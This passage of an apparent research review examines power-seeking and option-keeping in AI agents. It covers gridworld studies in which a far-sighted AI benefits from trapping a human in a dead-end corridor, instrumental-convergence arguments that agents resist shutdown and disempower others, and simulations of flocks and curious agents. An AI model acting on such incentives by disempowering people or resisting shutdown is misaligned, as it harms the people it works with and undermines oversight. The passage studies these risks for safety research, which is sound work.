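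where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ are the two policies, and the AI's formula is the same with the letters exchanged. The human's policy is no longer the best one available, because the human learned it in a world without a trained AI. The order of training reflects an assumption that AI will learn so much faster than people that they will seem to stand still.

### Nine squares and two agents

On the 3-by-3 grid, each agent can be on any of nine squares, and they can share one, so there are 81 joint states. When the agents' goals are identical, the human has the most POWER with both agents in the centre. Its POWER is slightly higher when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are reversed (0.914). The AI trained second and pursues their shared goal more skilfully, so its options are worth more to the human than the human's own. The two agents' POWERs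 are necessarily equal in every state, with a correlation of exactly 1, because both always receive the same reward at the same moment.

With unrelated goals, the human still prefers the centre for itself but now prefers the AI in a corner. Wherever the human is, it has the least POWER when the AI is in the position that gives the AI the most options. The human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER, because the AI can exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so states that are better for one agent tend to be worse for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. The AI's POWER accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the human's.

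The result depends on each joint state having its own reward. This is an odd feature, because it means that every square's value to the human changes whenever the AI takes a step. This is how the agents affect each other even though they can walk through each other. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, neither would affect the other, and the correlation across the 81 states would be zero. Unrelated goals can therefore produce conflict without physical contact, but the calculation gives little idea of how often this happens.

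The researchers also mixed the two cases by giving the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWERs rose to zero when that probability reached about 0.2, though a different way of mixing would change this threshold. Correlated goals can be a poor guide to safety, because an AI might agree with a person about almost everything and still prefer above all else the outcome that the person most wants to avoid.

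### A maze where agents can block each other

The follow-up used a maze with 31 open squares, which gives the two agents 961 joint states, and kept their goals unrelated. Harris and Suo then added a physical interaction by forbidding the agents from sharing a square, which leaves 930 states. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWERs.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
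|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule brought the interests of short-sighted agents slightly closer together. Agents that are side by side now get in each other's way, so both do better apart. The rule lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 when the AI was next to the human in a corridor, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 when the AI was at a junction.

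Far-sighted agents became more opposed. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, where the AI can trap the human by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in the corridor and the AI is close enough to block the way out, and the human's POWER is much lower in those states. The effect appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9. Below that, the AI doesn't look far enough ahead to value the trap.

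Blocking the corridor also reduces the AI's own freedom, since it has to stay there. According to Harris, the AI in this maze would rather keep its own options than shut the human in, but it values being able to shut the human in. Immobilising the other agent was more attractive on the staircase, where an agent could jam a switch without losing any of its own freedom.

### A human who cannot adapt

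The human in these calculations learned its policy while the AI was moving at random, and that policy stays fixed, so the human never learns to avoid the trap. A real person who had spent a day stuck in the corridor would stay out of it afterwards. Some of the human's lost POWER may therefore come from its fixed policy rather than from the conflict of interests.

We also cannot learn from the calculations how an agent would come to model another. The program that computes the AI's policy treats the human's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, so the policy takes that behaviour into account without the AI having to watch the human and work out what it will do. The AI may hold no separate information about the human. The results support only the claim that other agents affect how many options an agent has.

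The set-up also excludes equals who keep adapting to each other, such as evenly matched chess players, and agents that are unsure of each other's goals. Two builders who want the same house but don't know each other's goal might each hoard bricks to make sure it gets built. A calculation in which the AI has a perfect model of the human would miss this. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on examples, not on a systematic investigation.

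### Options as a means and as an end

Each of these agents pursues one particular goal rather than POWER, which the researchers calculate afterwards by averaging over goals. An agent that seeks options for their own sake can be modelled as one whose reward is POWER itself. On the small grid, such an AI would go to the centre and stay there, leaving a human with unrelated goals somewhat worse off. In the maze, the AI would stay close to the corridor whenever the human entered it. The AI would value the human's freedom only if it could rely on the human to serve whatever goal the AI turned out to have, which identical goals guarantee.

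An agent with a goal behaves differently once it has enough options. Harris describes a machine whose only goal is paperclips as first accumulating POWER and then using it until none is left. (With random rewards, the formula would give 0.5 rather than zero for a final state with no way out, but this doesn't change the argument.) If the best reward on the grid is in a corner, an agent seeking that reward leaves the centre and stays in the corner.

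*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which this difference causes a very large loss of reward. An agent moves round a loop of three states. It spends a long time in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward, which sends it back to the common state. It can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely. Suppose the goal's reward is 1,000 and each round includes 100 steps in the common state. A round then takes 102 steps and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step.

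Suppose a designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 50 because it is useful. The agent can then earn 50 per step by waiting there forever, but only about 10.3 by going round, so it waits and never reaches the goal. Under the original rewards, waiting earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The example requires a goal that the agent can't visit often and a useful state where it can stay, and many environments have neither. But it shows that even if options help with almost any goal, it doesn't follow that an agent rewarded for options will behave like one that has a goal. Anyone who draws that conclusion also has to argue that the agent will eventually use its options, or that having them is good in itself.

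### How much power-seeking follows from having goals

Philosophers also dispute how far agents with ordinary goals will seek power. Suppose state A offers, after some relabelling, every future that state B offers, and perhaps others. Turner and colleagues, who introduced POWER, proved that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour A as favour B. They argued that most goals give an agent reason to avoid being switched off, since a shut-down agent has only one future. They also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

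Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power for many goals doesn't imply that agents will pursue it, let alone so ruthlessly that they permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people may reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. For the same reason, a co-player who opens doors on request was worth more than a paralysed one.

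One of Thorstad's objections applies quite differently to an agent that seeks options for their own sake. The objection is that the theorem counts shuffled versions of an agent's goal, while the agent acts on the goal it has. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, and most shufflings of a decent person's values favour one of these over helping her across, but that doesn't make the decent person dangerous. The objection seems right for goals that come from training, because training doesn't assign values at random. But an agent whose reward is POWER does act on an average over possible goals, so the count matters for this agent.

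The other objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent can move about freely but can only count sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most goals would favour entering, which would give designers an easy way to retire a dangerous agent. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. An agent that maximises POWER, with a separate random reward for every state, would enter if Dreamland were large enough, and once inside it would have no reason to predict other agents. One shutdown state scores 0.5, and a Dreamland of 99 states scores 0.99.

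In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to earlier work by Thorstad and Gallow and defends part of the claim that artificial agents will pursue power by default. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If an agent has random preferences among outcomes and one set of lotteries contains all of another plus some extra, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

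Information that takes no time or resources to acquire never shrinks the set, just as knowing the context never lowers empowerment. The criticism therefore doesn't rule out an incentive to learn what a co-player will do, at least when learning it takes no time or resources and the co-player doesn't react to being studied.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to do. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the remaining 75% spread over the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes all the others will choose the first option, while an agent that wants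 only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. POWER can rank every state only because someone has first chosen the goals to average over.

This ambiguity matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Among many agents of similar strength, pursuing power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney accepts that the general argument may predict little in that case.

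An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, where each person would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each person then has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power to get its way depends at least partly on the others being unable to stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that wants power will try to disempower others. The maze is one case where it does, with a far-sighted AI, a corridor with one exit and a human who cannot learn to avoid it.

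## Simulations of groups in which every agent keeps its options open

Each agent in the maze pursued a particular goal, and the researchers calculated the value of its options afterwards. Other researchers have simulated whole groups, sometimes of several hundred agents, in which every member acts to keep its options open. These agents learn little or nothing. At each step, a program works out which futures are open to an agent and picks the action with the best score. This is a good way to find out what happens when everyone in a group follows such an objective, but a poor way to find out whether agents would come to model each other. A planner needs a forecast of its neighbours before it can plan, and the researchers supplied that forecast themselves instead of having the agents learn it.

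### A flock from a count of views

In Charlesworth and Turner's simulation, the earlier example of future state maximisation, discs move on an endless plane. At every step a disc can carry straight on at 8, 10 or 12 radii per step, or turn 15 degrees to the left or right and move at 10 radii per step. Each of the 40 sensors in its retina covers 9 degrees, and registers 1 if other discs block more than half of its arc and 0 otherwise. The disc's view is therefore a string of 40 ones and zeros, which doesn't record how far away the other discs are or which disc is which.

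The disc plans with a tree of future positions. Each of its five possible moves leads to five more, to a depth of four moves, which gives 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 positions, or 156 for each first move. The disc makes the first move that leads to the largest number of distinct views, and the program then discards the tree and builds a new one.

Charlesworth and Turner give a small example of a disc with four sensors and two possible moves. One move leads to the views 1010, 1000, 1000 and 1010, which makes two distinct views. The other leads to 1010, 1000, 1100 and 1011, which makes four. The disc chooses the second move because the score counts distinct views, regardless of their content.

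In simulations with 50 discs, the group stayed together and moved in nearly the same direction, although no rule required the discs to stay close or line up. The researchers measured alignment by drawing an arrow of length 1 for each disc's heading and taking the length of the average arrow. This length is 1 if all the discs head the same way and close to 0 if their headings are random. The flock scored about 0.98, so headings usually differed from the group's direction by about 11 degrees. The score is within 1% of a typical value for starlings.

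An objective that rewards variety can produce an orderly group because the variety it rewards is in each disc's possible futures, and an orderly group offers more of it. A single disc more than about 25 radii away is too small to trigger a sensor, and two discs that fly in opposite directions move 20 radii further apart at every step. A disc that leaves the group therefore soon has an almost empty retina, and most of the positions it can reach give the same few views. If it flies alongside its neighbours, a small change of speed or direction is enough to rearrange them in its view. The discs also settled at a density where their neighbours blocked roughly half of the retina. There are about 138 billion ways to block exactly 20 of 40 sensors, compared with 91,390 ways to block exactly four.

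Collisions were roughly 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control comparison, partly because of how the program handles them. The discs can pass through each other unharmed, but the program treats a collision as the end of a branch and counts no views beyond it, so a disc that risks a collision loses part of its score. The program has no comparable rule favouring cohesion or alignment.

If the discs started too far apart, or with headings too mixed, their trees could not reach a flock within the planning horizon and the discs broke up into smaller groups, as happened in a run with 500 discs. When 50 discs planned fewer than four steps ahead, individuals left the flock more often. The number of sensors also mattered, because with very many of them every view is unique and all five moves get the same count. The simulation is therefore better evidence that such agents would maintain a flock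 than that they would form one when scattered.

### The forecast the researchers supplied

Charlesworth and Turner state that a disc must assume how the others will move in order to count its future views. Their basic assumption is that the others fly straight at normal speed, which is nearly true in an aligned flock. But the flock is aligned partly because the discs plan with this assumption, so the researchers tried other forecasts to see whether the discs would still flock.

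In one alternative, the disc expects its neighbours to maintain a certain level of alignment. Each imagined neighbour in turn changes direction if this brings the group closer to that level, and otherwise flies straight on. In another, the imagined neighbours follow the Vicsek model, a standard physics model in which each particle lines up with those around it, subject to random error. Both forecasts require a value for the neighbours' future alignment. The researchers guessed this value, ran the simulation and used the measured alignment of the resulting flock as the next guess. Whether they started too high or too low, the guesses converged on one value, at which the discs produced the alignment they expected. With the first alternative, a guess below about 0.9 made the flock break up.

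These versions are self-consistent in a limited sense, since a disc may expect the right amount of disorder and still be wrong about what any particular neighbour will do. The researchers also compared the forecast with the flock and corrected it themselves, from outside the simulation. Charlesworth and Turner suggest that evolution would favour animals able to predict their group in this self-consistent way. That is plausible, and the idea that models of others emerge depends on a step of this kind, but no disc in these simulations corrected its own forecast.

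The only learning in the study was imitation. Charlesworth and Turner trained a neural network on 10 million decisions by the planning discs. The network took a disc's speed, current view and previous view as input and chose one of the five moves. It has no tree and makes no explicit forecast, yet its flocks closely resemble the originals. It needed the previous view, presumably because a single snapshot does not show which way the neighbours are moving. If a direct mapping from two snapshots to a move is enough to produce a flock, one cannot conclude from flocking alone that the members predict each other. The network might contain an implicit forecast, but only a test of its internal state could establish that.

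### When the forecast is wrong

Devereux and Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, replaced the count of views with an entropy. For each possible move $\alpha$ the score is

$$S(\alpha) = -\sum_{\psi} p(\alpha,\psi)\,\log p(\alpha,\psi),$$

where $p(\alpha,\psi)$ is the share of the imagined positions after that move that give the view $\psi$. Suppose two moves each lead to 100 positions and four distinct views. If one move gives each view 25 times, its entropy is 2 bits. If the other gives one view 97 times and the remaining three once each, its entropy is only 0.24 bits. A plain count would treat the two moves as equal.

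Aligned flocks appeared again, mostly when the discs moved fast and turned moderately. With other settings the discs stayed together without lining up, and some groups rotated. The researchers compare the flocks to birds, and the disordered and rotating groups to insects and fish.

They then tested how much the forecast matters in groups of 250 discs that planned six steps ahead. They added random turns to the neighbours' imagined paths but left the discs' real movements alone. Small errors made the flock more orderly. Alignment peaked when the random turns were about 5 to 7 degrees per step, which roughly halved the misalignment within the largest cluster. Alignment declined with larger turns and disappeared at around 45 degrees. When the researchers instead added random turns to the real movements, alignment disappeared at around 12 degrees.

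Their explanation is that a disc's neighbours don't actually fly perfectly straight. By several rough estimates, a disc's heading in these flocks varies by about 5 to 9 degrees per step. The flock was therefore most orderly when the forecast's uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. This is the most direct evidence from these simulations that forecast quality affects what a group does. It is limited evidence for an incentive to predict, because the researchers measured alignment and not how many options each disc gained from a better forecast. Flocking also persisted with very poor forecasts.

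A completely accurate forecast may be impossible, because each neighbour is also planning, using a forecast that includes the disc itself. In a group of 50 with four-step trees, a disc that worked out its neighbours' choices by assuming that they expect everyone to fly straight would have to compute about six million views per decision instead of 780. Its forecast would still be wrong if the neighbours did the same. Devereux and Turner leave open whether a fully self-consistent version can be computed. An agent that learned its neighbours' habits from experience could avoid this regress, because it would not have to derive those habits from their objective.

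Agents can also stay together without predicting each other's behaviour. Mann and Garnett (2015), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, consider eight agents that choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other leads to one, and the two possible arrangements are equally likely. If each agent is equally likely to end up at any of the five options, the group tends to favour the door that leads to four. Averaged over the two arrangements, there is a 17% chance that all eight choose the same door, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin.

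In a more general version, each door leads to a randomly branching tree of options. If neither tree can die out, individuals can produce the group's pattern with a simple rule. When $n_A$ agents have already chosen door A and $n_B$ have chosen door B, the next one chooses A with probability

$$\frac{n_A+1}{n_A+n_B+2}.$$

If three agents have chosen A and one has chosen B, the next chooses A with probability two thirds. An agent can follow this rule by counting, without knowing what the others can do or want. Mann and Garnett derived the rule mathematically and did not simulate moving agents. They also assume that the rule evolved and that individuals who follow it are not trying to maximise anything. But their result supports the conclusion drawn from the neural network, that agents can stay together in a way that keeps options open without modelling each other.

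### Other agents as interference

Neighbours are useful to the discs because they make the view more varied. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues instead treat neighbours' actions as noise that interferes with an agent's control of its own future. Their method comes from the interference channel in communications engineering, where, for example, several pairs of people use radios on the same frequency and each listener hears the other speakers as noise.

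The researchers first approximate the motion of the whole group by a linear one, so that effects simply add up. Write $G_{nm}$ for the effect of agent $m$'s actions on what agent $n$ will observe, $S_m$ for the spread of actions that agent $m$ might take, and $Z_n$ for agent $n$'s sensor noise. The total noise for agent $n$ is

$$N_n = Z_n + \sum_{m\neq n} G_{nm}\,S_m\,G_{nm}^{\top},$$

and its empowerment is

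$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\left|\,G_{nn}S_nG_{nn}^{\top}+N_n\right|}{\left|N_n\right|},$$

where the vertical bars stand for a determinant, which here measures how widely the observations can spread in all directions together. With a single dimension, this reduces to the formula with $S$, $N$ and $J$ given earlier.

Each agent must divide a limited budget of strength among its possible actions. Suppose it has a budget of 3 and can influence two aspects of its state, one with a noise level of 1 and the other with a noise level of 2. The best division is 2 for the quieter aspect and 1 for the noisier one, so that noise plus strength equals 3 in each. This gives 1.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the agent uses its whole budget on the quieter aspect. If the second aspect had a noise level of 5, the agent would do best to give it nothing. Engineers call this method water-filling, because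 water poured into a vessel with an uneven bottom also settles at a common level.

One agent's division changes the noise for all the others. The program therefore recalculates each agent's best division in turn, given the current divisions of the rest, until no division changes. This procedure, called iterative water-filling, ends at a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium only determines how much empowerment each state offers. An egoistic agent treats its neighbours as a source of unpredictable interference when it values a state, but assumes they do nothing when it chooses a real action. Neither assumption comes from experience or describes neighbours who are all moving towards states of higher empowerment.

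### Linked pendulums

Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums. Each has a motor at its hinge and observes only its own angle. An elastic tendon joins their tips. A pendulum is easiest to influence when balanced upright, because a slight push then determines which way it will fall.

If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the other one back. If the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums could stand upright together. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a pendulum that dominated its partner. If both motors were too weak, neither pendulum swung upright.

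*Empowerment* by Salge and colleagues had already described this range of outcomes in a summary of work by Philippe Capdepuy. When several agents selfishly maximise their empowerment, one may gain only at the other's expense, all may do well, or they may reach a more complex equilibrium. Changing a motor can be enough to move the pendulums from rivalry to joint success. Equal strength keeps each pendulum from dominating the other, but nothing in the objective would stop it from dominating a weaker partner. A person coupled to a much stronger machine with the same objective could not rely on that restraint.

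The researchers then gave the right-hand pendulum the altruistic policy, with the left-hand pendulum's empowerment as its objective. The left-hand pendulum now stood upright over a much larger range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not get up under the egoistic policy. A stronger helper extended the range further. This shows that help of this kind can work, but the programmers told the helper whom to help and supplied the formula for that agent's empowerment, so it did not have to discover what its partner could do.

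### A flock that splits in two

The second test used 125 agents that moved at constant speed. Each had a built-in tendency, taken from the Vicsek model, to align with its neighbours' direction. It could also steer, and observed only its own heading. Without steering, the flock soon lined up almost perfectly and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily, because each agent's heading depended increasingly on the group's.

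Under the egoistic policy, average empowerment stayed much higher and alignment stayed near zero. The agents formed a band containing two streams that moved in opposite directions, so their headings cancelled out in the average even though they were not random. Within a stream, neighbouring agents probably lined up closely.

In a run with 100 agents, one leader followed the egoistic policy, and the other 99 followed the altruistic policy and acted to increase the leader's empowerment. The 99 lined up with each other, and the leader flew against them. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others gave up much of their own freedom of direction. This is a clear case of agents helping another agent to their own detriment, but it again depended on the programmers choosing which agent to help.

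### Why similar objectives produced different groups

Charlesworth and Turner's discs and Shah and colleagues' agents all keep their futures open, but the discs line up while the agents resist lining up. A third simulation produced neither pattern. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, placed 800 round agents in a square 80 diameters wide. Each agent simulates many random walks from its current position, assuming that all the others stay still, and moves so that its possible paths become more diverse.

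When the imagined walks covered less than one diameter on average, the agents spread out. At 3.2 diameters they formed short chains, at 5.6 the chains formed a labyrinth, and at about 10 they joined into honeycomb-like cells. In a chain, neighbours block an agent on two sides but leave the other two open, and long chains leave more room overall than an even scatter does.

| Simulation | What distinguishes one future from another | Effect of neighbours | Assumption about neighbours | Resulting group |
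|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlesworth and Turner | The pattern of other discs in view | They supply variety | They fly straight on | One aligned flock |
| Hornischer and colleagues | The agent's own path | They take up space | They stay still | Chains, then cells |
| Shah and colleagues | The agent's own heading | They pull it towards their direction | They interfere, but are idle when the agent chooses an action | Two opposing streams |

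The most likely explanation is that the agents observe different things, and Shah and colleagues also stress the choice of sensor. A disc whose options are measured by its possible views of other discs would lose most of them if it left the group, whereas an agent whose options are measured by its own possible headings gains nothing from having neighbours and loses control when they make it align with them.

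Physical coupling also matters. The discs exert no force on each other except when they collide, so if they observed only their own headings, their neighbours would hardly affect them otherwise. In the Vicsek flock, an agent that flies with its neighbours meets resistance whenever it tries to turn away. One that flies directly against them is probably like an upright pendulum, because once it turns slightly, their pull turns it further. This would explain why the leader flies against the rest. It would only partly explain the two streams, because agents inside a stream still have neighbours going the same way, although the opposing stream may weaken their pull.

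These three simulations differ in several respects, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the sensor. Salge and colleagues review results that come closer, in which an agent shares a grid with a box. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it can also sense the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because it can tell apart outcomes that differ only in where the box is. A box that it can't push lowers its empowerment nearby by blocking the way. A neighbour can likewise be something to act on or an obstacle.

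In the other result, Capdepuy and colleagues simulated agents that maximise empowerment and sense how many others lie in each direction. In empty space their sensor readings don't vary, and in a dense crowd they have no room to move. The agents formed clusters and other structures that balanced varied readings against room to move. So empowerment can bring agents together as well as drive them apart, depending largely on which sensor the designer chooses.

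### Improving the world for oneself and for others

An agent might also help others without sensing them. Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, simulated a single agent in a small world of cubes inspired by Minecraft. The agent has 12 possible actions, which let it walk, climb one cube at a time, and pick up, place or destroy blocks of earth. The program scores a state by the number of places the agent could reach from it in 15 steps. There are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions, so the program tries 10,000 at random.

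In a world whose lower half was solid earth, the option-seeking agent built something like a staircase within about 100 time steps and could then reach the upper levels. An agent that acted at random left the ground almost unchanged. In a world packed with earth, the option-seeking agent dug tunnels.

Salge and Polani point out that the staircase remains useful if a similar agent takes the builder's place. They infer that in a group, an agent that improves the world for itself would also improve it for the others, and that such agents might jointly build up their surroundings as insects build a hive. A selfish drive could then produce shared benefit without any agent needing a model of another. However, they base this argument on a world with one agent and did not simulate a group.

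The benefit depends on how similar the agents are, since the stairs suit the builder's own way of moving. It also depends on what the agent builds. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) added lava that kills the agent on contact. A dead agent has no empowerment, so the drive includes a form of self-preservation. When a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of its world, it usually put a block across the stream and walked over, which left a bridge that other agents could use.

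In another world the lava spread, and the agent survived in every one of about 50 runs. Most often it took refuge on an island of blocks, sometimes a single block with no room for anyone else. The next most common solution was to dig a cave and seal it from above, which gave the agent more room to move. In other runs it stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Each of these defenses would be precarious if other agents were present. For example, a second agent that needed a block could take one from the cave's roof and let the lava in on the first.

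Salge and colleagues accept that an unpredictable second agent would lower the first agent's empowerment. They suggest that agents could help each other simply by improving different parts of the world, but that building something together would probably require attention, communication and some ability to predict the other. For example, two agents building a bridge together each have to anticipate where the other will put the next block.

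## Training without a set task: curiosity, competition and evolving populations

Programmers supplied the forecasts in the simulated flocks and pendulums, so those simulations could not show whether agents come to predict each other. In the experiments below, agents had to learn or evolve whatever they knew about each other, usually without being rewarded for it. Some of the agents were curious, some played a competitive game, and some only had to survive long enough to reproduce. Researchers rarely measured what these agents could predict about each other, so one usually has to infer it from their behaviour.

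### Robots that seek learning progress

In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) reported an early experiment of this kind with robot dogs. They put a Sony AIBO on a play mat with an object it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit, and a second AIBO that they called the adult. The adult was out of reach and ran a fixed program. Whenever the learning robot made a sound while looking towards the adult, the adult repeated the sound at a lower pitch.

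At each step the learning robot set seven numbers, which controlled its head, arms, mouth and voice, and tried to predict five sensor readings. Three showed whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of its nose. The other two were the pitch and length of any sound it heard. The robot started with no information about what any of these numbers meant.

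As the robot gained experience, its program divided the possible situations into regions and trained a separate predictor for each one. The reward in a region was the recent fall in that predictor's error. The program measured this fall by comparing the average of the latest 26 errors with the same average 15 predictions earlier. The robot usually chose the action with the highest expected reward, but acted at random about a third of the time.

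A typical run took about half a day. The robot first moved aimlessly, then practised with one part of its body at a time, for example by barking at the object it could bite. Next it learned to bite that object and hit the hanging toy. Finally it concentrated on making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies. Most runs went through similar stages, though Oudeyer and Kaplan had not yet compiled statistics across runs.

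The drive that led this robot to a social activity was general, since its reward treated the adult like any other object. But to predict the adult's reply, the robot needed to know only what sound it had made itself and where it was looking, so a wall that returned the same sounds would have interested it just as much. Oudeyer and Kaplan suggest that vocal exchange came last because pitch and length vary continuously, which makes them harder to predict than the yes-or-no readings for biting and hitting. The order of the stages therefore reflects the robot's sensors more than any preference for company. The researchers inferred the robot's interest in the other robot from where it looked and what it did.

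Researchers later extended this approach to speech. According to *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, Moulin-Frier and colleagues modelled an infant that first learns to control its voice, then produces unarticulated sounds and finally simple syllables. Their simulation included a vocal tract, hearing and interaction with peers. Triesch proposed that imitation could come from a general drive to compress information, which would lead a learner to match its own actions to a tutor's.

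### Curious agents in a room with others

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) gave a curious agent camera images instead of five readings. They placed the simulated agent in a room ten metres square with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. In the main version, one network inferred the agent's action from a series of images. A second network predicted how large the first one's errors would be after each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with large predicted errors.

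The agent first learned to recognise the effects of its own movements, and its errors fell. They rose again when it discovered the objects, whose behaviour was harder to learn. It eventually spent about 60% of its time with an object in view and within reach, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. When there were two objects, the agent gathered both and played with them together if its second network looked 40 steps ahead, but not if it looked only five steps ahead.

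The room in this experiment contained no other agents, although the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence about social attention. Haber and colleagues proposed adding other agents as a next step, and noted that the agent would then also need to predict what the others would do.

Kim and colleagues, a group that included Haber, took this step in 2020. Their curious agent stood in the middle of a room and could only turn. Around it were spheres that all looked alike but moved differently, and it could see only one kind of behaviour at a time. Some spheres stood still, some went back and forth, and some wandered at random. The researchers called the others animate, because their movements depended on objects or on other agents:

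- A reaching sphere visited several objects in turn, and the objects moved from time to time.
- A chasing sphere pursued another sphere, which fled when it came too close to the edge of its area.
- A mimicking sphere copied another's path after a delay.
- A peekaboo sphere hid when the curious agent looked at it, peeked out if the agent kept looking, and came back when the agent looked away.

The researchers calculated the learning-progress reward by comparing the current predictor's error with the error of a running average of its earlier versions, weighted towards roughly the last 2,000 updates. An older method compares the current predictor with the version one update earlier, but the two are often so similar that the measured progress is almost zero everywhere.

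Kim and colleagues compared these two rewards with three others. The first, random network distillation, is a novelty reward for complex observations. A network learns to copy the output of a fixed, random network, and the agent earns more reward where the copy is still poor, which is mostly in unfamiliar situations. The second reward was high where three separately trained predictors disagreed, and the third was plain prediction error. The table shows how well the agents predicted the spheres after training, compared with an agent that turned at random. A score of 2 means roughly half the random agent's error.

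| Reward | Score with four kinds of sphere | Score with one animate behaviour and three random spheres | Tests in which the agent fixated on random spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over a running average | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over one update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement between predictors | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
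| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

Prediction error had worked for Haber and colleagues because nothing in their room moved at random. Here it led the agent to watch the random spheres every time, another case of the noisy-TV problem, and the agent learned less than if it had turned its head at random. With the running-average reward, the agent turned to the animate spheres early in training and watched them less once it could predict them. The exact scores are uncertain because they vary a lot between behaviours and come from the best five of ten runs.

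This is the clearest evidence that an intrinsic objective can direct an agent towards other agents and improve its model of them. Kim and colleagues measured the improvement directly. For spheres that moved towards objects, they tested the agent's predictions with the objects in new places. An agent that had only memorised the spheres' paths would have failed, so the predictions had at least some of the flexibility expected from knowledge of a goal.

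But the researchers had built in much of the model. The agent's predictor received the positions of the visible spheres and only forecast their future positions and whether they would be in view. It had a separate network for each group of spheres that affected each other, and the researchers specified which spheres belonged to each group. They had first tried a single network for all the spheres, but it failed. The preference for watching animate spheres therefore emerged in the experiment, but the researchers had supplied the division of the world into separate agents.

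The spheres also followed fixed programs, and the agent could use its predictions only to decide where to look. Kim and colleagues wanted to study rooms in which every agent is curious. That would be a much harder test, because the other agents would be learning too.

### A novelty bonus in a game of hints

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. A good hint depends on how the other player will interpret it, so researchers often use the game to test reasoning about others.

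In the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran describe an experiment in which Hanabi agents received three rewards: the game score, a novelty bonus from random network distillation, and a reward that the program learned in order to raise the score. In the best mixture, the score and the novelty bonus each had a weight of 0.495 and the learned reward 0.01.

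Over ten runs, agents with all three rewards did better than agents with the game score alone (p = 0.013). They also scored higher than agents with the game score and the novelty bonus, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.061). The learned reward brought no clear benefit without the novelty bonus. So the novelty bonus may well have caused most of the improvement, probably by helping the agents find useful hints early in training.

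The researchers did not measure whether the agents had become better at reasoning about each other, and they say they don't know what caused the improvement. All the players used the same network, so each player's partner was a copy of itself. Copies can settle on a private code of hints without learning anything about how a different player would think. The agents were also learning a set task throughout, so the result cannot show what novelty-seeking would do on its own.

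### Hide-and-seek and the autocurriculum

Competition can keep agents learning without any reward for curiosity. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and neither team scored, so the hiders had time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite.

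The agents had a task, then, but no reward for touching an object, working together or predicting anyone. Over several hundred million games they went through six phases:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and sheltered inside.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers pushed ramps up to the shelter and jumped in.
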